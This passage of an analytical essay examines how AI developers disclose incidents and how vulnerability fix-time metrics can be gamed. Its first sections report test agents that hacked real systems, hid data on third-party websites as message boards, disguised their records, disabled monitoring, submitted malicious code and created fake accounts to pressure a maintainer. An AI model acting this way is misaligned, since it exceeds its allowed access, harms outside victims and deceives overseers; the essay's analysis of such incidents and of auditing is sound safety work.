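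The scope of METR's work excluded the events in May, the breach of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and OpenAI's investigation and remedies. These bear most directly on how OpenAI treats risk. METR learned a great deal about the agents but had no mandate to examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June. It also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when.

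METR also acknowledges that it relies on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It says this affected judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. For a full investigation, METR wants to be able to run the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder.

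### More cases, and a lawsuit

Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reported that OpenAI's review had found further escapes during internal tests. In September, however, according to TechRadar, an outside report revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, which OpenAI had known for weeks without telling the public.

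In an explanation reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki case similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already shared. It added that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and tests. The point about standards is fair, but the incident involved someone else's website, and its owners had an interest in knowing about it even if the behaviour was not new to OpenAI.

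ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report that agents had also left data in the comments on a chemistry teacher's site and on the personal websites of Polish technology workers. People like these are unlikely to work out that an AI company was responsible, so whether a developer finds and tells them is a better test of its habits than how it treats a well-known company with its own security team.

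California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about all the incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July and that every major AI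 lab has found the same problem.

No court has yet tested these claims. The gap between 80 and 27 could include serious cases, or it could consist mostly of agents that opened a web page they shouldn't have. The missed warnings of May and June are better evidence for Bonta's claim about culture, because OpenAI itself has confirmed them. But busy staff could also have missed them because they failed to recognise something nobody had seen before. That excuse was reasonable in May but much weaker by 5 July.

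### Anthropic's incidents

Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point about other labs. Both companies said in the weeks after the break-in that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has an entry dated 30 July for a test that Anthropic ran with the security firm Irregular. An internal Claude model couldn't reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into a real company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

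The victim might have noticed an intruder but would have had trouble tracing it to Anthropic, so Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive than OpenAI's of 21 July. But it came only after OpenAI had received the worst of the publicity, when a similar admission was less damaging and reporters were asking every lab the same question.

Anthropic's other well-known case took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* records 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in tests that began on 26 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The institute announced them itself on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it published a fuller analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.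 Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute shares the blame, because it had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off five days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what could happen in a test. It was therefore examining its own mistake, which made its investigation less independent than METR's in that respect. But it controlled its own records and didn't need Anthropic's permission to publish, so its investigation was more independent of the developer than METR's was of OpenAI.

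Anthropic had no choice about whether this incident became public, but it did choose how to describe it. Its October analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". OpenAI's first statement called its models "hyperfocused", which makes a break-in sound like too much diligence. Anthropic's wording is franker, though Anthropic had more than two months to choose its words and OpenAI had a day.

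### Whoever looks hardest finds the most

Incident counts are a poor way to rank companies because they depend on how much each company discloses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 24 of them from public documents. Of these 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Most other developers contributed none. Anthropic's count is higher because it described more cases in enough detail for METR to include them, which does not show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

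METR's own tests had a similar problem on a larger scale. METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated and, after a quick review, listed only the ones it considered most interesting. A stricter reviewer would have reached a different total from the same tests.

The number of recorded incidents at OpenAI rose after July partly because staff went back through old records. Some of the newly counted cases predate the attack on Hugging Face. A rising count may mean that a developer has started to look properly, just as a hospital may record more errors because its nurses feel able to report them. To compare two developers, an outsider would need to know how many agent runs each reviewed, over what period, and what its reviewers counted as an incident. Without that information, 80 incidents at one company and five at another are very weak evidence of which is safer.

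### What the law requires

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents, but they cover less than their names suggest.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Who gets the report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
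| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | A state office for AI oversight | A yearly report from that office |
| EU AI Act | The provider learns of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office | Nothing automatically |
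| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | The manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | The manufacturer must inform affected users |

All five time limits start when the company knows something. A developer that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have run until 25 July, and the nine days before OpenAI noticed would not have counted.

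The definitions also exclude a lot. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' efforts to disguise their records come close to meeting this definition, but a lawyer could dispute nearly every condition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Bonta sued under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

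The EU rules also have gaps. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale that month, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident. The code of practice is voluntary, though a developer that signs it accepts its deadlines.

The Cyber Resilience Act is closest to the subject of fix times, because it requires a manufacturer to report a flaw that attackers are already using, even before a fix exists. It covers products such as coding tools that customers install, but mostly not chatbots that exist only as websites. It defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and it is an open question whether that describes an agent trying to cheat on a test. If the break-in had happened after 11 September, the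 answer would have determined whether JFrog had to report the flaws in Artifactory within 24 hours.

Most of these reports go to officials and are not made public. Regulators may soon know much more about how developers handle incidents, but customers and journalists will still depend on what companies decide to publish.

### Openness by choice and under pressure

A company may publish a detailed account of an incident because it wants to learn from what happened, or because it expected the facts to come out and preferred to disclose them itself. The account may read the same in both cases, so a better guide to the company's motive is whether the facts would have come out anyway.

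Announcing an incident is stronger evidence that a developer is careful when outsiders could not have found the incident themselves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If an incident is certain to come out, a careful developer might announce it 95% of the time and a careless one 85%, since both gain by speaking first. An announcement then raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to only 53%. If no outsider could find the incident, the announcement rates might be 60% and 20%, and an announcement would raise the chance to 75%.

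OpenAI's announcement of 21 July is close to the first case. Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an account that the agents used for storage, so it would probably have identified OpenAI within days. OpenAI was right to announce the connection promptly, but most companies in its position would have done the same.

OpenAI's admission in August that staff had seen an alert on 27 June and let the test continue is much better evidence. No victim could have found that in its own records, and it made OpenAI look worse. But it might have come out anyway, because Reuters had been talking to people with inside knowledge for a month. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, which outsiders also couldn't have seen. That disclosure came within days of Bonta's subpoena, so it is harder to attribute to a habit of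 openness.

The wiki case counts against OpenAI. The undisclosed incidents in Bonta's complaint would too, if a court finds that some were serious, because the company was free to disclose them and chose not to.

Anthropic's system cards do best on this test. Thirteen of the cases in METR's list concern Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April, three months before the break-in made such admissions common. Most of these cases had no outside victim who was likely to complain. The evidence is still open to doubt, because Anthropic chose which cases to include, and an account of a model escaping its limits also advertises the model's capabilities.

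A company's disclosures about an incident can later be used against it. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure in the lawsuit, and lawyers at other developers will have noticed. If courts punish only what companies reveal, careful developers will reveal less, and outsiders will lose their best evidence. Penalizing companies for concealing incidents would work better than penalizing mainly those that disclose them.

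Anthropic's record also shows that a developer can be open in one area and not in another. The company published 21 accounts of its models' misbehaviour but fixed the Claude Code sandbox without issuing an advisory.

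## How can the number improve while safety does not?

A company that decides what to disclose has some control over the dates outsiders use to calculate its fix times. Hardly anyone ranks AI developers by those times today, so developers have little reason to manipulate them. That would change if large customers, insurers or regulators began to rely on fix times. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people, because they change their behavior to suit the measure.

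### The eight-minute ambulance

English health care provides a well-documented example. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the star ratings that the government published for health service organisations in the early 2000s. Managers of badly rated organisations faced public embarrassment and could lose their jobs. Ambulance services had a key target of reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some services managed only 40%. At the end of the first year in which the target counted towards the ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

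Part of that improvement came from how times were recorded, not from faster responses. In accurate records, the number of responses falls unevenly as response times get longer. Some services' records instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes. Inspectors found evidence of such changes at a third of ambulance services. The rules also did not make clear when the clock started, and services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening.

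In another case, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. This harm did not show in the hospital's figures for new patients. Bevan and Hood point out that people who see only that an organisation has met its target can't tell whether it has improved, neglected other work, defeated the purpose of the target or altered the data.

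Targets can still do some good. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared England, which publicly ranked its ambulance services, with the rest of the UK, which had the same eight-minute target but no public ranking. England met the target, and the others missed it by wide margins. Some English services had altered their records, so we can't tell from the comparison how many patients got an ambulance sooner. But it suggests that publishing AI developers' fix times would make at least some of them try harder.

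An independent record helps to distinguish real improvement from improvement only in the reported figures. In 2004–05, English hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. For a vulnerability, the person who found it is best placed to keep a second record.

### Where the clock starts and stops

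A company can report shorter fix times by measuring from when its staff confirm a flaw instead of from when the report arrives. The hypothetical coding assistant maker in the first section released its fix 39 days after the report arrived, but 28 days after it confirmed the flaw at the end of triage. Measuring this way would also give a company less reason to hurry triage, since those days would no longer count.

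The remedy is to use the finder's date, preferably one that the finder publishes early, as Project Zero does, because a company can't change a date that is already public.

Strange dates do not prove manipulation, however. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has studied Anthropic's ledger of the flaws its models found in other people's software. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) noted several flaws that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. After the ledger's August update, Garrity counted 18 of them. Subtracting the report date from the patch date gives these flaws a negative time to fix, so including them in an average would make the maintainers look faster than they were.

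Garrity suggests innocent explanations, such as the maintainers finding the flaws themselves or another researcher reporting them first. In one such case, the security firm AISLE found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic also had a large backlog of unreported findings, and the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to fix the flaw. In its glossary, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only if the patch arrived after the report, which is a sensible way to keep these cases out of the total.

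*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* found the same pattern in six flaws, which maintainers had patched an average of 331 days before anyone reported them. The study treats this as a sign of silent fixes, but the dates alone fit either explanation. An analyst should therefore list such cases separately and ask when the vendor first learned of the flaw. One such case is Anthropic's Claude Code fix, which came out three days before an outsider reported the flaw.

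A company can also record a flaw as fixed before users have the fix. Beer (2022), another Project Zero researcher, described a flaw in Mali graphics chips that the upstream vendor had already fixed, while phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo were still vulnerable. The vendor could have called the flaw closed before any of those phones' owners had a fix. England's ambulance services dealt with a similar problem. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a redesigned target for the most serious calls depended on when the right vehicle arrived.

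A software release may contain only part of the repair for a vulnerability. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, a public collection of Java software libraries, and found that about 24% took more than one code change to fix. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) also notes that many entries in the US National Vulnerability Database list several patches for one flaw. Hasan and colleagues count a flaw as fixed for users only from the first release that contains all of the changes, and a fair measure of AI developers should do the same.

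### Reports that leave the count

A reviewer who closes a report as a duplicate, out of scope or too minor can remove it from the average. Closing the report is often the right decision, because popular programmes receive the same report many times and some finders don't read the rules.

But finders often disagree with these decisions. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) reports interviews with people who look for flaws in return for bounties. Sixteen of them, a majority, recalled disputes with companies, usually over whether a flaw counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. These disputes are not evidence that the companies cheated, since the finders had money at stake. More worryingly, two said they might not report a possible flaw at all, to avoid an argument about scope. Even a complete record of incoming reports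 would miss such unreported flaws.

A company that promises to fix critical flaws within a week can keep the promise by rating fewer flaws as critical. Finders, by contrast, have an incentive to overstate severity. One maintainer interviewed for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve* (2024) said that reports were "almost guaranteed to be high severity" because finders chose the highest ratings in the hope of a larger reward.

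Anthropic's ledger shows how far apart the finder's and maintainers' severity grades can be. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded by late August, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Outside security firms had graded 1,868 findings by 2 November, and Anthropic reports that their grade exactly matched Claude's in 88% of cases. The firms rated about 76% of those findings as critical or high, and Claude 77%. The two comparisons cover different sets of flaws, so they can't settle whether the maintainers grade too low or Claude grades too high. Anthropic argues that maintainers apply their own projects' rules, which Claude doesn't know. Anthropic also hired the firms, so they are not fully neutral judges.

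It would be better if neither side paid the assessor directly, perhaps by using a fund that all the developers contribute to. The company should link each duplicate report to the earlier one and measure response time from the earliest date. It should also not be able to exclude a report as out of scope if it then fixes the flaw, since the fix suggests that the flaw mattered.

### What two new labels can do to ten reports

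An invented example shows how much relabelling can improve the number. A company receives ten reports. It fixes eight of the flaws, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 30 and 60 days. The other two are still open after 120 and 200 days. The mean time to fix the eight flaws is 122/8, or 15.25 days.

The company then relabels the 30- and 60-day cases as out of scope. The mean of the remaining six is 32/6, or about 5.3 days. The company now appears almost three times as fast, although it fixed nothing sooner.

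| Measure | All ten reports | Without the two relabelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to fix, fixed flaws only | 15.25 days | 5.3 days |
| Still open after 13 days | 40% | 25% |
| Still open after 60 days | 20% | 25% |
| Oldest open flaw | 200 days | 200 days |

The survival curve of all ten reports drops by ten percentage points at each fix. It reaches 50% on day 8 and 20% on day 60, then stays flat until the data end on day 200. The company therefore fixed half of the reported flaws in about a week and left a fifth unfixed for months. The ten flaws had been open for a total of 442 days, so the average time to fix them all must be more than 44 days, about eight times the relabelled figure.

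A survival curve doesn't correct for relabelling by itself. As the table shows, leaving out the two cases improves the curve at day 13 as well, so the analyst has to keep every report in the data, whatever the company calls it.

If the company stops giving dates for a report after rejecting it, the analyst can treat the report as a censored observation. If both relabelled cases are censored on day 14, the curve stays at 40% until day 200, and relabelling makes the company look worse. Censoring therefore removes the incentive to relabel real flaws, but it would be unfair to a company that had rejected invalid reports, so someone independent has to check at least a sample of the rejections.

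### Silence about fixes

If a company fixes a vulnerability without announcing it, the case won't appear in any public data set built from advisories. A company that announces only its quick fixes can therefore publish an excellent average response time, even if every date it reports is accurate.

*Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 250 bounty reports of flaws that had no entry in the public CVE catalogue. In 70% of them, nobody explained why. In 20%, someone said that a fix or patch already existed, and in 13% the finder or someone else had asked for a CVE and heard nothing back. The maintainers may have had good reasons for leaving flaws out, especially minor ones, but an analyst who relies on the catalogue would miss all 250.

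Developers sometimes have good reason to fix a vulnerability without drawing attention to it at first. Hasan and colleagues call 43% of the fixes in their data silent, meaning that the code change itself carried no link to information about the vulnerability. Guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend leaving that information out because attackers read public code. All of these flaws later received a CVE, so the public was notified, though late or discreetly. Silence is a problem when a company still publishes nothing after users have the fix.

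The study gives only modest support to the idea that earlier notice makes users safer. Of the cases where researchers could see a dependent project adopt a fixed version, 85% came after the flaw's public disclosure. The share was barely different, at 88%, for silent fixes released before disclosure. Most projects picked up the fix in a routine update. Projects with automatic version updates took a median of 10 days after the release, compared with 111 days for those without the update tool, although better-run projects may also be more likely to automate. An advisory still helps customers check for past attacks and outsiders assess the vendor.

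Terms that forbid finders from publishing, like OpenAI's, also keep cases out of the data. A company could mostly solve this problem by letting every finder publish, after 90 days, when they reported the flaw, how severe they thought it was and whether a fix exists. Attackers couldn't learn how the flaw works from these facts.

### A patch that stops only the demonstration

A vulnerability report usually comes with a demonstration of the attack. The quickest fix is to block that demonstration, even if the underlying mistake remains and an attacker can reach it another way. The measured response time ends with that fix, and a later report of the second route is timed separately.

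Maddie Stone (2022) of Project Zero looked for this pattern among zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Researchers had detected 18 of them in 2022 by 15 June. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days from the previous year. In one Windows case and one Chromium case, the vendor had blocked the path used in the demonstration but had not fixed the root cause. An iPhone patch checked a number against an upper limit but not a lower one. In WebKit, a correct fix from 2013 stopped working after a change in 2016, and attackers were using the flaw again by 2022.

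Google (2023) counted 41 zero-days in 2022, of which 17 (41%) were variants. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told IT Brew that year that 10 to 20% of the flaws it bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. Both figures are shares of flaws, so neither gives the share of patches that fail. Vendors release thousands of patches a year, so a small fraction of bad ones could produce 17 variants. Attackers also have good reason to look near old flaws, which makes variants more common among exploited flaws than among flaws in general.

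The Zero Day Initiative responded by shortening its usual 120-day disclosure deadline for bugs that result from incomplete patches. Vendors now get 30 days if a patch for a critical flaw has failed and attackers are using the flaw or probably will, 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws if the first patch offers some protection, and 90 days for less urgent cases (Gorenc, 2022, *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*). Gorenc explains that poor patches leave customers unable to judge their risk and make them spend money installing a second patch.

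This policy could make patches worse by shortening the deadline, since Hurley (2022), reporting on it for IT Brew, attributed the decline in patch quality to vendors moving too fast. The policy makes more sense as a penalty that vendors know about in advance, because a vendor that expects only 30 days for a second attempt has a reason to spend more time on the first. Stone recommends that vendors also show the planned repair to the finder before releasing it, so that the finder can test whether it fixes the root cause.

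A measure of response speed can include the same penalty by reopening the original case when a variant appears. If a vendor patches a flaw in 20 days, hears of a variant a year later and patches that in another 20, the usual method records two fixes averaging 20 days. Reopening the case records one fix that took 405 days. The rule needs some judgement, however. The first repair of the WebKit flaw worked for about three years, so the count should resume from the change that broke it rather than run continuously from 2013.

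### Easy flaws first

A team can also lower its average by changing the order of its work. Suppose one engineer has four minor flaws that take a day each to repair and one dangerous flaw that takes ten. Starting with the minor ones produces fixes on days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 14, an average of 4.8 days. Starting with the dangerous one produces fixes on days 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, an average of 12. Both orders take 14 days in total, but the one with the better average leaves the dangerous flaw open four days longer.

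Fixing the easy flaws first can be the right choice. It closes each of the four minor flaws ten days sooner, a total of 40 flaw-days, but leaves the dangerous one open four days longer. If the dangerous flaw does less than ten times as much expected harm per day as a minor one, customers are better off with the easy flaws fixed first. A plain average looks better with this order however harmful the dangerous flaw is, so companies should publish a separate curve for each severity grade, which only works if they don't control the grades.

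### Work that nobody times

The hospital that neglected its follow-up patients moved effort from unmeasured work to measured work. Bevan and Hood describe emergency departments that did this temporarily, bringing in extra staff and cancelling scheduled operations while the government was measuring their waiting times. Public Finance reports that some ambulance patients who were not in immediate need, and who were not covered by a target, waited several hours.

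An AI developer under pressure to answer outside reports could move engineers away from searching for unreported flaws, or from working on flaws in model behaviour, which have no comparable deadline. Its fix times would improve while the risk to the public grew. This is probably the hardest route to detect, because every published date would be correct. The evidence for this kind of shift comes from health care, and software companies may behave differently, but their managers also have to choose where to put scarce staff.

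Timing more kinds of work would help a little, but a company can always find something that is still untimed. A better defence is to ask the staff. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing-home inspections in the US and Australia, where inspectors could nearly always expect a useful tip from an employee. An auditor who visits at short notice and interviews engineers privately may learn things in a day that would never show up in the fix times.

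### A specification that is harder to game

A customer or regulator could ask every AI developer to publish its response record under the following rules.

| Rule | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count every report | Rejected and duplicate reports stay in the record, with a reason and a link to any earlier report | Worthless reports fill the record |
| Let an outsider set severity | An independent assessor grades a random sample and every report that the company rejects or downgrades | Fees and delays |
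| Include open cases | The company publishes a survival curve for each product, starting from the finder's date | Hard repairs look like neglect |
| Show the slowest tenth | The company lists its oldest cases one by one and explains each delay | Explanations may reveal too much |
| Count repeat flaws | A new flaw with the same root cause reopens the old case | Arguments over what counts as the same cause |
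| Count missing advisories | Any fix without a public notice after 30 days goes on a list | Customers have more notices to read |
| Commit to records in advance | The company publishes a hash of each report soon after it arrives | Extra administration |
| Plant test reports | An auditor poses as an ordinary finder | Staff spend time on invented problems |

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing even one letter of the document produces a different hash, and nobody can work out the text from the hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret report today and the report itself after fixing the vulnerability. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that the company has not changed the date or the severity in the report.

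Anthropic already does this for the flaws that its models find. Its ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each hash covers details including the discovery time, the description and the severity grades known at that point. Withdrawn entries stay visible and are labelled. But the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash, so outsiders need a dated copy of the ledger from someone else to prove the timing. The same method would work for reports that outsiders make to Anthropic, which the policy behind the ledger generally doesn't cover. Those entries would be more informative about Anthropic itself.

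Hashes can't reveal a report that the company never entered in the record. Finders could catch some omissions if they received a receipt with the hash of their report, and auditors could catch others by planting reports. An auditor might send in a realistic report about a harmless flaw that a few trusted employees had placed in an isolated copy of the product, then check whether the report appeared in the record with the right date. If a company leaves out 20% of its reports at random, an auditor who plants ten has an 89% chance of catching at least one omission. If it leaves out only 5%, the chance falls to 40%, and the auditor would need 45 planted reports to raise it to 90%.

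The company should know that tests will happen but not which reports are tests. Bevan and Hood compare this kind of monitoring to speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Like the secret prompts for retesting a model, the tests lose their value once staff can recognise them. Auditors should send them only to companies that have time to handle them, and not to the volunteers who maintain open-source projects, who already have too many real reports.

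### Costs and objections

Outside grading would be slow if it covered every report. By 2 November, Anthropic's six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws its models had flagged, about one in six, and Anthropic says human review limits its pace. Grading a random sample takes less work, but a company with only twenty reports a year would need nearly all of them graded for the result to be informative.

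Honest companies would also look worse at first. In the ten-report example, a company that followed the rules would publish that a fifth of its flaws had no fix after 60 days, while a rival with the same record could advertise an average of 5.3 days. Bevan and Hood warn that organisations that start out honest can learn from such comparisons that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. This would badly weaken a voluntary specification, so large customers or regulators would have to demand the same record from every developer.

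Faster fixes may be worse. The rule on repeat flaws discourages careless patches, but a variant can take a year to appear, and an executive who wants a good figure this quarter may not care. A fixed pass mark would add to the pressure, because if regulators required a fix within 30 days, companies would have a reason to rush a repair that needs 35. They would also have little reason to finish a ten-day repair well before the deadline. Basing next year's target on this year's results would give companies a reason to hold back, since a better result would raise the target. Soviet factory managers understood this, and Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Publishing the whole curve without a pass mark avoids both problems, though readers will probably set their own.

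The most serious objection is that a public list of open flaws could help attackers. Google faced this concern when Project Zero began to announce new reports. Willis replied that the announcements contain no technical details and are "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He accepted that they might bring unwelcome attention to vendors that have no other companies to warn. His July 2025 answer is probably less reassuring now that AI models can search a named piece of software for flaws quickly and cheaply.

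The specification doesn't require developers to name a product while its flaw is open. Anthropic's ledger keeps the name of the affected project secret until the disclosure window closes, and a developer could do the same with its own products, publishing only a hash and a report date at first. The survival curve for a small product might still reveal which product is affected, so the developer could group small products together until the fixes were out. But companies that build on the affected software would then lose the early warning that Project Zero's announcements give them. The developer could warn those companies privately, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.
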